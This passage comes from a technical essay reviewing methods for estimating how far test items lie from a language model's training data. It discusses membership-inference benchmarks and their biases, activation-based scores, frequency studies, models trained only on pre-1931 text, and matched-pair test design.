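Many earlier tests took training texts from before a model's cutoff and non-training texts from after it. WikiMIA, for example, divides Wikipedia text by date. A method can do well on such a test by detecting differences in subject and vocabulary between years. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows how to expose this with a blind test, which tries to separate the two groups without using the model. If the groups come from the same source, a blind test should do no better than chance. It can do better if the groups differ in date, if researchers collected them slightly differently, or if one group contains outliers.

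The problem has persisted. *FiMMIA* (2025) trained simple classifiers on features of the samples themselves and found severe differences between the two groups in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked.

Rewriting texts creates a similar problem. To remove the difference in dates, Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, took news articles from a single month and had other programs translate, alter or rephrase half of them. They used 100 examples of each kind to find neurons that were active more often for one kind than the other. With rephrased articles as the outside texts, their method reached an AUC of 0.997. On scientific abstracts, where the outside texts were not rewrites, it reached only 0.57 to 0.59. The neurons probably responded largely to the style of machine-rewritten text.

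### Methods from 2026

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PDR* that the first tokens of a text provide the best evidence of membership, because later tokens are easy to predict from context whether or not the model has trained on the text. They therefore multiply each token's score by a weight that falls steadily along the text, in the simplest version from 1 at the first token to 0 at the last. This raised the average AUC of Min-K%++ by up to 0.047 on WikiMIA. On MIMIR, a harder test that Duan's group built from texts with matching sources, the average rose only from 0.554 to 0.558, and that average leaves out two sources that fit the method's assumption poorly. The weighting needs only the token scores, so it is easy to try, but it does not make membership inference reliable.

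*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, which describe how a training step on a text would change the model's weights. A familiar text should produce smaller changes, concentrated in fewer places. The paper summarises the gradients in eight statistics per weight matrix and trains a small classifier on these statistics, using texts known to be in or out of the training data. The method therefore needs labelled examples and access to the model's weights.

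Zhang and colleagues' classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 on WikiMIA with LLaMA-7B. When they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another, the AUC fell to between 0.66 and 0.68. One of its best results also suggests that it partly learns differences between the texts. With LLaMA-7B, it reached 0.95 on a collection of generated mathematics problems from the Pile, but Meta did not list that collection among LLaMA's training sources.

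Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Using Min-K% Prob on the same mathematics collection, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92 for one Pythia model, while Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.49 for five. The two groups presumably used different versions of the test or different settings.

*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to show that a model has not trained on a dataset. Two models that have not trained on a set of documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict. If one of the models then trains on the documents, the rankings become less similar. For a set of unseen Wikipedia texts, the rank correlation between Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b was 0.84. After Pythia-410m trained further on data that included those texts, the correlation fell to 0.25.

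Their test uses three models:

1. The target model $T$, whose training history is in question.
2. A reference model $R$ that cannot have seen the documents, for instance because it is older than they are.
3. A copy $D$ of the reference model, which the tester trains on the documents and also trains to imitate the target.

If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two models' Min-K%++ scores, the test statistic is

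$$\Delta = \rho(R, T) - \rho(D, T).$$

A $\Delta$ clearly above zero means the target behaves more like the model that has not seen the documents. The tester recalculates $\Delta$ on 10,000 random resamples of the documents to check whether a positive value could be due to chance.

The test correctly found that four Pythia models had not trained on eight datasets, and it did not give that result for a model that had. However, its accuracy depended on the reference model. When Shetty and colleagues used Pythia-160m as the reference instead of Pythia-1b, the test wrongly found that the trained model had not trained on three of the four datasets they tried. The test also assumes that a model trained on all of a dataset or none of it, and its results became less stable with fewer than 150 documents. With a large enough reference model, a tester could use it to check that a whole set of test items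 is new to an open-weight model.

### Why membership is not distance

Even a perfect membership test would show only whether an item was in the training data, not how far it is from that data. A three-digit sum missing from the training data, for example, can still be close to that data.

For the same reason, the poor record of membership inference does not show that these scores are bad measures of distance. In a controlled test, the texts inside and outside the training data come from the same source, so both groups are about equally probable under the training distribution, and a good measure of improbability should score them similarly. In WikiMIA, the outside texts come from a later period, so they do differ from the training distribution. A score that responds to this difference is a misleading test of membership. It may still be a reasonable measure of distance, but membership benchmarks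 can't show whether it is.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a tester treats the two as the same. Chi and colleagues wrote questions about cause and effect based on news from after January 2024, which was after the training cutoffs of the four models they tested. They also used Min-K% Prob, which indicated that the news texts were fresher to the models than the material in three older tests. All four models did worse on the new questions, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the harder version. Chi and colleagues concluded that the freshness of the texts was the main cause.

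The dates already showed that the texts were new. The Min-K% scores add only that the texts were less predictable to the models, which could also be due to a difference in style. The new questions differed from the older ones in other ways, since the harder version was designed to include misleading causal claims. The results are compatible with an effect of distance from the training data, but also with the new questions being harder.

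### Activations

With a model's weights, a tester can record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. The simplest approach is to ask how far these numbers are from their usual values. Let $h$ be the list of activations for a text, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of such lists over a large sample of ordinary text. The Mahalanobis distance is

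$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the spread in that direction. A deviation of 5 counts as 5 where the standard deviation is 1, but as 0.5 where it is 10. If the training data are undisclosed, the sample used to estimate the spread has to come from somewhere else, and the result is strictly a distance from that sample.

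*At the Edge of Understanding* proposes a more elaborate score based on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features. For an activation $h$, it computes the feature strengths $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features stay inactive. Because the autoencoder learned to describe ordinary activations briefly, unusual ones should need more features, or rarer ones, and the reconstruction should be worse. The "energy score" adds up both effects:

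$$E(h) = \frac{\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2}{m} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $m$ is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's own training set, and $p_i$ is the share of that set on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on 1% of the set adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, a feature active on half of the set adds nothing, and a more common feature lowers the score.

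The researchers first tried this on a small version of GPT-2 trained only on the typo-free TinyStories. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. With a typo in every word, the autoencoder used nearly 30% more features than for clean text. The mean energy score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. As one would expect, it was higher for Shakespeare (600.4) than for modern poetry (558.0), and both scored higher than clean stories.

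The energy score also separated clean stories from misspelt ones better than two older scores did. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At 20% typos, no two of the three scores had a correlation above 0.09. At 80%, the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.66. For small departures from the training data, a tester who chose a different score could therefore get an almost unrelated ranking of the same items.

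The best evidence that the energy score reflects what a model has yet to learn comes from further training. When the researchers trained the small model on misspelt stories, its final loss was over 3% lower with high-scoring stories than with low-scoring ones. This check does not depend on whether the model answers test questions correctly. The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B produced only minimal gains.

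### Are typos far from a real model's training data?

The study then added typos to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. In Llama, the number of active features rose along with the errors. The researchers had no activation scores for the two GPT models because they could reach them only through an interface.

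These results would support the accuracy claim if misspelt questions were far from the models' training data. But typos are common on the web, and the researchers say that Llama's training data probably contained many of them. A question with one misspelt word in twenty looks like an ordinary forum post. Typos in three-quarters of the words are surely rarer, but GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 percentage points with typos in just 5% of words and only another 6.1 between 5% and 75%.

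A repeat of the experiment on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to keep its questions out of training data, makes distance an even less likely explanation. Typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. On the original MMLU, typos in only 5% of the words had lowered it by twice as much. The models may have memorised parts of the original public test, so that even a small change to the wording disrupted their recall.

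Typos can also do harm in ways unrelated to distance. They can change how a word splits into tokens, which is a problem for Llama but not for the small model. They can also remove information, which is why the researchers left numbers alone. But they did change capital letters, which can turn "CO" (carbon monoxide) into "Co" (cobalt). The study reports average accuracy, not agreement between repeated attempts at the same question, so it does not test the scatter claim.

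The energy score has a further limitation for Llama, because the researchers used an existing autoencoder trained on a million chatbot conversations, not on Llama's training data. The score's baseline for normal text, including $m$ and every $p_i$, therefore comes from those conversations. A textbook passage could get a high score because people rarely paste textbooks into a chatbot, even if Llama was trained on thousands of textbooks.

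### The circularity problem

A more basic problem with all of these scores is that they may predict failure because they reflect the model's uncertainty rather than distance from the training data. Suppose 100 test items are equally close to the training data, but half are hard. The model assigns lower probabilities to its answers on the hard items and gets more of them wrong. A tester who uses those probabilities to measure distance will find that "distance" predicts errors, even though all the items are equally distant.

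Kang and colleagues' measure of familiarity had this weakness. Scores based on the question alone are less affected, because they are computed before the model answers. They are still affected somewhat, because difficult questions often contain rare terms, long numbers or complicated sentences, which make the text less predictable.

| Score | What the tester needs | What else can make an item look far |
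|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Log-probabilities for the reply | Anything that makes the item hard or ambiguous |
| Perplexity of the question | Log-probabilities for a supplied text | Names, numbers and other unpredictable text |
| Comparison with a reference model | The same from two models | Differences in the models' size or skill |
| Min-K% Prob | Log-probabilities for a supplied text | A few rare or misspelt words |
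| Mahalanobis distance | Weights and a sample of ordinary text | An unusual format or subject for that sample |
| Energy score | Weights and a sparse autoencoder | Gaps in the autoencoder's own training set |

A tester can reduce the problem by taking the score from a model other than the one being tested. The tested model's uncertainty then can't affect the score, though both models may still assign low probability to a question that is hard for every model. The tester can also compare only items of similar difficulty, and check whether the score agrees with counts from public text, which don't depend on any model. If a score predicts errors but is unrelated to those counts, it probably measures difficulty.

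### What closed interfaces still allow

Most closed models provide too little information for any of these methods. When an interface returns log-probabilities for the model's own words, they measure its confidence in its answer, which is the score most exposed to circularity. Perplexity and Min-K% Prob need log-probabilities for text the tester supplies. Shetty and colleagues say some commercial models provide the access their test requires. However, the test needs the full probability distribution, which current closed models withhold, as far as Michaelov and colleagues know.

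Variation in a model's answers to a repeated question can't serve as the measure of distance, even though a tester can always measure it. The scatter claim predicts that variation, so using it to measure distance as well would make the claim true by definition.

A tester can also give a closed model the first half of a published test item and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive second half word for word, the item was almost certainly in its training data, and the tester should discard it. If it doesn't, the item may still have been in the training data, because models can't recite most of what they were trained on.

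The most useful option is to score the items with one or more open-weight models and then give them to the closed model. This assumes that different models tend to assign low probability to the same texts, and Shetty and colleagues' figures offer some support. On five sets of unseen documents, Pythia-410m's rankings correlated at 0.68 to 0.84 with those from models up to 17 times its size. But all of those models were trained on the same corpus, so agreement with another developer's closed model could be considerably lower.

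## Checking the estimates on models with known training data

When a model's training corpus is open and searchable, a tester can count how often an item's facts, words or steps occur in it, then see whether the model fails more often, or less consistently, on items the corpus hardly covers. The tester can also check the method used for closed models by estimating each item's distance from the training data without using the corpus, from a stand-in corpus or from log-probabilities, and comparing the estimates with the true counts.

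Comparing the estimates with true counts matters because a poor proxy can hide a real effect. If a proxy's errors have nothing to do with what makes items hard, then

$$r(\text{proxy}, \text{accuracy}) = r(\text{proxy}, \text{distance}) \times r(\text{distance}, \text{accuracy}),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two quantities. Suppose that distance and accuracy correlate at −0.40. The counts of question-and-answer pairs that Kandpal and colleagues compared between corpora agreed at 0.87 or better, so a tester who used them would still find a correlation of about −0.35. Nik Khah's counts of whole sentences agreed at only 0.15, which would leave −0.06, too little for most studies to detect. (Both figures are rank correlations, so the calculation is approximate.) A proxy whose errors do follow difficulty, such as the probability of the answer, can have the opposite effect and produce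 a correlation when distance does nothing.

### Counting in the real corpus

Arithmetic was an early test case. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted the whole numbers in the Pile, the public corpus behind GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then gave GPT-J a few worked examples followed by a question such as "What is 24 times 18?" Their measure is the performance gap, the difference in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenth of the numbers:

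$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{top } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } 10\%).$$

The table gives GPT-J's results with eight worked examples. For the time conversions, the frequency is how often the number occurs near the unit.

| Task | Average accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Hours to minutes | 36.3% | 74.6 points |
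| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 points |

The gap for multiplication probably overstates the effect of frequency. The first number in each question was below 100, so the top tenth contained only about ten numbers. Most were probably small or round numbers, like 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply as well as common. Comparing 23 with 24 is fairer because they are almost the same size, and GPT-J's accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between them. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that other differences between the numbers may remain.

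Even the rare numbers in this test occurred millions of times in the Pile, yet accuracy still rose with frequency. This fits a gradual decline in accuracy away from the training data better than a boundary inside which a model is reliable.

The result for decades shows that the method is uninformative when accuracy is close to 100%. When average accuracy is 99.6%, accuracy on even the worst tenth of the items must be at least 96%, so the gap can't be large, however much frequency matters. GPT-4 already multiplied small numbers perfectly, so this test couldn't detect an effect of frequency in a current frontier model.

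The evidence about cause is better for factual questions. The largest version of BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of trivia questions right when about 10 training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. To check whether questions about rare facts are harder, Kandpal and colleagues compared answers from five people per question, all of whom could read the relevant text, and scored each person against the other four. Unlike the models, people did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, so harder wording doesn't explain the models' failures. The comparison doesn't measure how hard the facts are to learn, though, because people had the answers in front of them.

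Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4. They chose 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both a chosen question's subject and its answer, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did significantly worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, while both models did poorly on questions that had few to begin with.

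This is close to an ideal test of the causal claim, because the questions stayed the same while the documents relevant to them were deleted from the training data. Its main weakness is that the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Testing both models on questions whose relevant documents were kept would have shown how much of the drop came from this general difference.

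In another experiment, models from the GPT-Neo family improved dramatically when given the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, most of all on rare facts. With the passage, their accuracy was lower on facts with higher document counts, as people's was. The models had evidently failed before because they lacked the fact, not because an unfamiliar question confused them. A tester can check any item the same way, by putting the missing fact in the prompt and seeing whether the model still fails.

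For facts, the study supports the accuracy claim and, to a large extent, the causal claim. *LUMOS* reached a similar conclusion about exposure and factual reliability in 2026. But Kandpal and colleagues took one answer per question and always chose the most probable next token, so their results can't show whether the wrong answers would have varied. They also dropped every question with no matching document, because a count of zero was more likely to come from a search error, so the study provides the least evidence about the items furthest from the data.

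Reasoning seems to depend on training text differently than factual recall does. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang et al., 2024) compared the output probabilities of Pythia models with how often related phrases occurred together in the Pile. The link was strongest for factual questions and weaker for translation and reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. These documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to simple mathematical problems. Many of the documents that influenced the mathematical answers demonstrated the method, and the same document tended to influence many problems of one type.

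Counting answers would therefore make many reasoning items look further from the training data than they are, so a tester should count demonstrations of the method instead. This would also help explain how Olmo 3 could do so many sums that Dalton's search did not find in its post-training data.

### How new are correct answers?

Davydov and colleagues measured how far a model's answers, rather than the questions it was given, were from its pretraining data. They applied their search by meaning to SmolLM and its successor SmolLM2, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. On their scale, new human writing typically scores 1, and lower scores mean less similarity to the pretraining data.

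Correct solutions to school mathematics problems were relatively close to the pretraining data, probably because there are few ways to write them. Correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were further away. Models trained to follow instructions also gave more distant answers than their base versions. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger SmolLM2 base model answered that it is not harmful, and this answer scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blockage in the digestive system, and its answer scored 0.51.

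The second score shows that a small model can give an accepted answer that is only about half as similar to its pretraining data as a typical reference answer. The results don't show whether distance leads to failure, because the researchers kept only correct answers for this comparison. They did this because nonsense is also unlike the training data and would have counted as highly novel. But the filter arguably let through a wrong answer, the warning about a blockage, since the reference answer says that gum passes through the digestive system. The search also covered only pretraining data, so an answer that closely followed an instruction-tuning example would still have looked new.

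A study of the scatter claim could reuse most of this work. It would measure how far each question is from the training data, sample about 30 answers to it, and check whether wrong answers vary more on far questions than on near ones. Open-data models make this practical because anyone can run them as often as necessary.

### Training on chosen data

Researchers who choose the training data can control how far the test problems are from it. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to add numbers of up to ten digits, then tested them on longer ones. Some of the models were already pretrained, and others started from random weights. In one test, a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters got none of the longer sums exactly right, even after training on about 524,000 sums.

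| Model | Sum | Correct answer | Model's answer | What the model seems to have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 83186863480 + 3 | 83186863483 | 8318686351 | Dropped the final 0, then added 3 |
| Pretrained | 39682995318 + 2 | 39682995320 | 3968299534 | Dropped the final 8 and added 2, but also carried 1 from 8 + 2 |
| From scratch | 26350789807 + 1 | 26350789808 | 2635079091 | Dropped the final 7, then added 1 in three places |

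The pretrained models consistently cut the long number down to the longest length in their training data and correctly added what was left. Accuracy was zero, but the failure was systematic, and someone who knew that length could often have predicted the wrong answer digit by digit.

Models trained from scratch rarely did this. They had trouble lining up the digits, and their errors look messier. The task and the training sums were the same, so what a model had learned before the experiment apparently affected how orderly its failures were. However, Zhou and colleagues found these patterns by reading examples. They don't say what share of the errors fits each pattern, or whether a model repeats its error when asked again.

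The study also shows why claims about distance from the training data need to specify how distance is measured. The researchers had some models process numbers one digit at a time and others in groups of up to three digits. An 11-digit number has more digits than any in the training data, but in groups of three it takes up four tokens, the same as the ten-digit numbers in that data. A pretrained model that used groups of three got 90% of sums right when one number had 11 digits and the other had up to eight. Its accuracy quickly fell to zero when a number needed a fifth token. The model's accuracy therefore followed the length of the numbers in tokens rather than digits.

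Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* and concluded more broadly that step-by-step reasoning fails outside the training distribution. They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step, then tested them with a changed task, length or format. The models did well near their training examples but failed after moderate changes.

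This is good evidence about those models, because the researchers knew exactly what they had trained on, but much weaker evidence about frontier models. A small model trained only on letter strings has no other knowledge to use when a string is too long, while a pretrained model has been trained on lists, counting and copying in thousands of other contexts. Zhou and colleagues' comparison suggests that this broader training can change the kind of errors a model makes as well as their number.

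### Models trained only on old text

An early training cutoff excludes a large body of knowledge from a model's training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of recent web text. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, according to talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

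The twin helps to distinguish the effects of distance and difficulty. A question about transistors is far from talkie's training data but close to the twin's. If talkie trails the twin by more on such questions than on questions that made sense in 1930, how hard the newer questions are in general can't explain the wider gap, because both models answer the same questions.

Removing questions about things talkie could not have read about, because they came after 1930, roughly halved the gap between the two models on tests of knowledge. This supports the accuracy claim, though the result was expected. The two models performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy.

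The rest of the gap has other possible causes. All of talkie's training text came from paper, and old scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The two models' corpora also cover different subjects, so the project's talkie-lm code page warns users to be careful when comparing them. A question from before 1931 could be far from talkie's data because few old books discuss it, or because the scans of those books are unreadable.

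### A Python test for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie's family of models could program in Python, a language that appeared six decades after the cutoff. They trained pairs of old-text and modern models at several sizes and gave them HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They then measured the share of problems that each model would solve at least once in 100 attempts.

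The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small edits of an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

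The successes were tiny and stayed close to the examples, which could support the view that models fail far from their training data. But a model trained on almost nothing about digital computers worked out which character to change. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It also fits Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' account, in which the examples in a prompt direct a model to combine what it has already learned. Ciphers and subtraction are much older than 1930, so only the notation was new, and it was in the prompt.

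The scoring doesn't test whether the model's failures are scattered. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100, so a problem can count as solved even if nearly every attempt failed. The same 100 attempts could show whether the wrong answers match, but the published results include only the successes.

Levine and colleagues call such models free of contamination by construction, but some text from after the cutoff got into the training data. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from old documents with modern introductions or modern documents with wrong dates. Facts about the United Nations wouldn't help a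 model with Python, but the leaks show that the filter missed some modern pages, so a tester should search the corpus for each test item as well as relying on the cutoff.

Other models of this kind have followed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, including TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historically bounded models.

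### Checking log-probabilities against a known date

An early cutoff also provides a check on log-probability as a proxy for distance from a model's training data. If the proxy works, the model should assign lower probability to text from after the cutoff than to text from before it. Researchers often express these probabilities in bits per byte, which is a text's negative base-2 log-probability divided by its length in bytes.

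Levine and colleagues computed this score for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The events became more surprising to talkie after its cutoff, with an especially clear rise in the 1950s and 1960s, and then the scores levelled off. The score could therefore separate events before the cutoff from later ones, but it couldn't rank the later ones by their distance from the training data. An event from the 2000s scored about the same as one from the 1960s, although it involves far more that was missing from talkie's training data.

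*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured bits per byte before and after the cutoffs of several models.

| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

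Later text was harder for every model to predict, as it should be if the proxy works. But the size of the increase is hard to interpret. Llama's ratio is as high as talkie's, although the world has surely changed less since 2023 than since 1930. Perhaps the later texts were harder for any model to predict. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio despite having the earliest cutoff, probably because this small model predicts even old text badly. These ratios are therefore not a reliable way to compare how far a text is from different models' training data.

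Comparing two models on the same text avoids part of this problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained a series of small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on Polish text from up to 1918 and compared them with modern Polish models on 14 terms. Words from the period took fewer bits to encode with the two old-text models in the comparison than with the modern ones, and later words took more. The comparison with a reference model gave the right direction in a case where the researchers knew the answer.

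The same study shows how scanning errors can distort the result. On scanned text, all the old-text models beat both modern models. On text from a transcribed source, the larger modern model came within 0.018 bits per byte of the best old-text model and beat the two smaller old-text models. Much of the old-text models' advantage on scans probably came from familiarity with scanning errors rather than with the language of the period.

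*Wieszcz-XIX* also reports an orderly error. Polish once used the ending "-cya" where modern Polish has "-cja". When the researchers gave the models text with the old spelling to continue, the two modern models switched to the new ending in 45% and 77% of the cases counted, compared with 3% for the largest old-text model. The modern models favoured the form more common in their training data, as McCoy and colleagues' argument about common answers predicts. Anyone who knows modern Polish could have guessed the direction of the error.

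### From open models to frontier models

Most of the models in these studies are old or small, and closed frontier models differ from them in size, data and post-training. But some findings have also held for models with undisclosed data. Kandpal and colleagues estimated document counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from OpenWebText, a public collection that resembles part of GPT-3's reported data. GPT-3's accuracy rose with these estimates, as BLOOM's did with the true counts. In later work, He and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models shared a frequency effect with OLMo. The link between frequency and factual accuracy thus seems to hold across developers, although these models all date from 2024 or earlier.

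The strength of the link transfers less well. In Razeghi and colleagues' experiments, frequency mattered much less for the smaller models than for GPT-J, because the smaller ones got most of the sums wrong whether the numbers were common or rare. A model that gets nearly everything right will also show a small gap, as GPT-J did on questions about decades. So as models improve on a task, the gap may first grow and then shrink. A tester can't infer from one small model whether the gap in a frontier model will be larger or smaller. Testing several sizes of one open-data family, on items that each size gets right about half the time, would give a better idea of what to expect.

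The number of documents needed to make a fact familiar depends on the size of the model. On trivia questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, so the smallest missed most questions even about very common facts. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for rare facts and estimated that a BLOOM model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. That estimate assumes that only size changes. Developers have since changed the data, the training methods and the time models spend reasoning, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

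General ability can also outweigh closeness to the training data. *Chronologic* (2026) found that recent reasoning models scored above 90% on its knowledge and fill-in-the-blank questions, although it tests how well models represent the past, which should favour talkie. Even the fill-in questions seemed too complex for talkie's instruction-tuned version. Talkie beat other open-weight models and GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given context, but it was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade and tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century. Its corpus probably contains more text from the later decades, so closeness to the training data varies even within the training period.

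Post-training is the greatest obstacle to transfer. ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder* compares the 1930 model talkie, whose original training data contained almost nothing about computers, with its modern twin, which was trained on a large sample of the web. After both were trained on 100,000 worked examples of software repair, they were tested on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software projects. On average, talkie solved 4.48% of the tasks and the twin solved 5.75%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

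Both scores are low, so the test might miss a difference that would show up on easier tasks. Even so, anyone who estimated talkie-1930-coder's familiarity with Python from its pretraining corpus would have judged the task very far from its training data and expected a much larger gap. Developers of frontier models train on far more practice tasks than this, and outsiders can't count them. The 1930 model solved between 16 and 23 tasks in each of five runs, but ricdomolm doesn't report whether they were the same tasks each time, so the per-run totals don't settle the scatter claim either.

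A tester of a closed model can therefore rely more on what open-data models show about the test items than on what they show about failure. If counts from several public corpora rank the items in the same order as one model's real training data, they will probably give a similar ranking for another model trained mostly on web text. If an open-data model gets an item wrong but answers correctly once the prompt supplies a missing fact, the item tests knowledge, and the tester can remove it before paying to run the closed model. The tester still has to measure again, on the closed model, how steeply accuracy falls with distance and whether the wrong answers agree with each other.

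## Writing test items that differ in familiarity but not in difficulty

To measure how steeply a closed model's accuracy falls with distance from its training data, a tester needs near and far items that are equally hard. Common and rare items picked at random won't do, because rare items tend to be harder for other reasons, such as taking more steps. As a rough model, suppose that an item's tendency to fail is its difficulty $b$ plus its distance $d$ multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The gap between a far item and a near one is then

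$$\text{gap} = \beta\,(d_{\text{far}} - d_{\text{near}}) + (b_{\text{far}} - b_{\text{near}}).$$

The tester wants to know $\beta$ but can observe only the total. If the far items are harder, a gap will appear even when $\beta$ is zero.

A matched pair is two items written to be about equally difficult. Both need the same steps and an answer of the same kind and length, but the task or the answer is much more common in text for one item than for the other. Sorting a list alphabetically and sorting it in reverse alphabetical order are one such pair. Another is the same programming problem set in a common language and in an obscure one.

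### Ciphers of equal complexity

The best-known study of this kind is *Embers of Autoregression*, in which McCoy and colleagues gave 11 tasks to five models, including GPT-4 and its smaller predecessor GPT-3.5. A simple fixed procedure solves most of these tasks, so how common a question or answer is should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues varied three factors separately:

- task probability, or how often text illustrates the task;
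- output probability, or how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text;
- input probability, or how likely the text in the question is.

They expected task and output probability to matter in many cases, but input probability to matter only when the model needs to have learned a fact about that specific input, such as a named person's date of birth.

To vary task probability, they paired common versions of five tasks with rare ones.

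| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Shift of 13 places | Shift of 12 places |
| Pig Latin, a word game | Words end in "-ay" | Words end in "-uv" |
| Acronyms | First letter of each word | Second letter of each word |
| Linear function | $\tfrac{9}{5}x + 32$, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | $\tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$ |
| Sorting | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order |

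For several of the tasks, they estimated the frequencies from public text. In C4, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13, and a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12.

To vary output probability, the researchers took sentences from a news site and made two altered versions of each. For the medium-probability version, they used a language model to replace some words with unlikely ones that still fitted the grammar. For the low-probability version, they shuffled the words of the medium version, leaving the first and last in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, which was not one of the models being tested. Most conditions had 100 items.

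GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of cipher messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. Task probability had an even stronger effect on the ciphers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift.

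Input probability mattered much less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. Input probability had little or no effect on most of the other tasks, but it had a large effect on questions about birthdays, as predicted. A tester who had varied only the wording of the questions might have concluded that familiarity hardly matters.

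### How well matched are the pairs?

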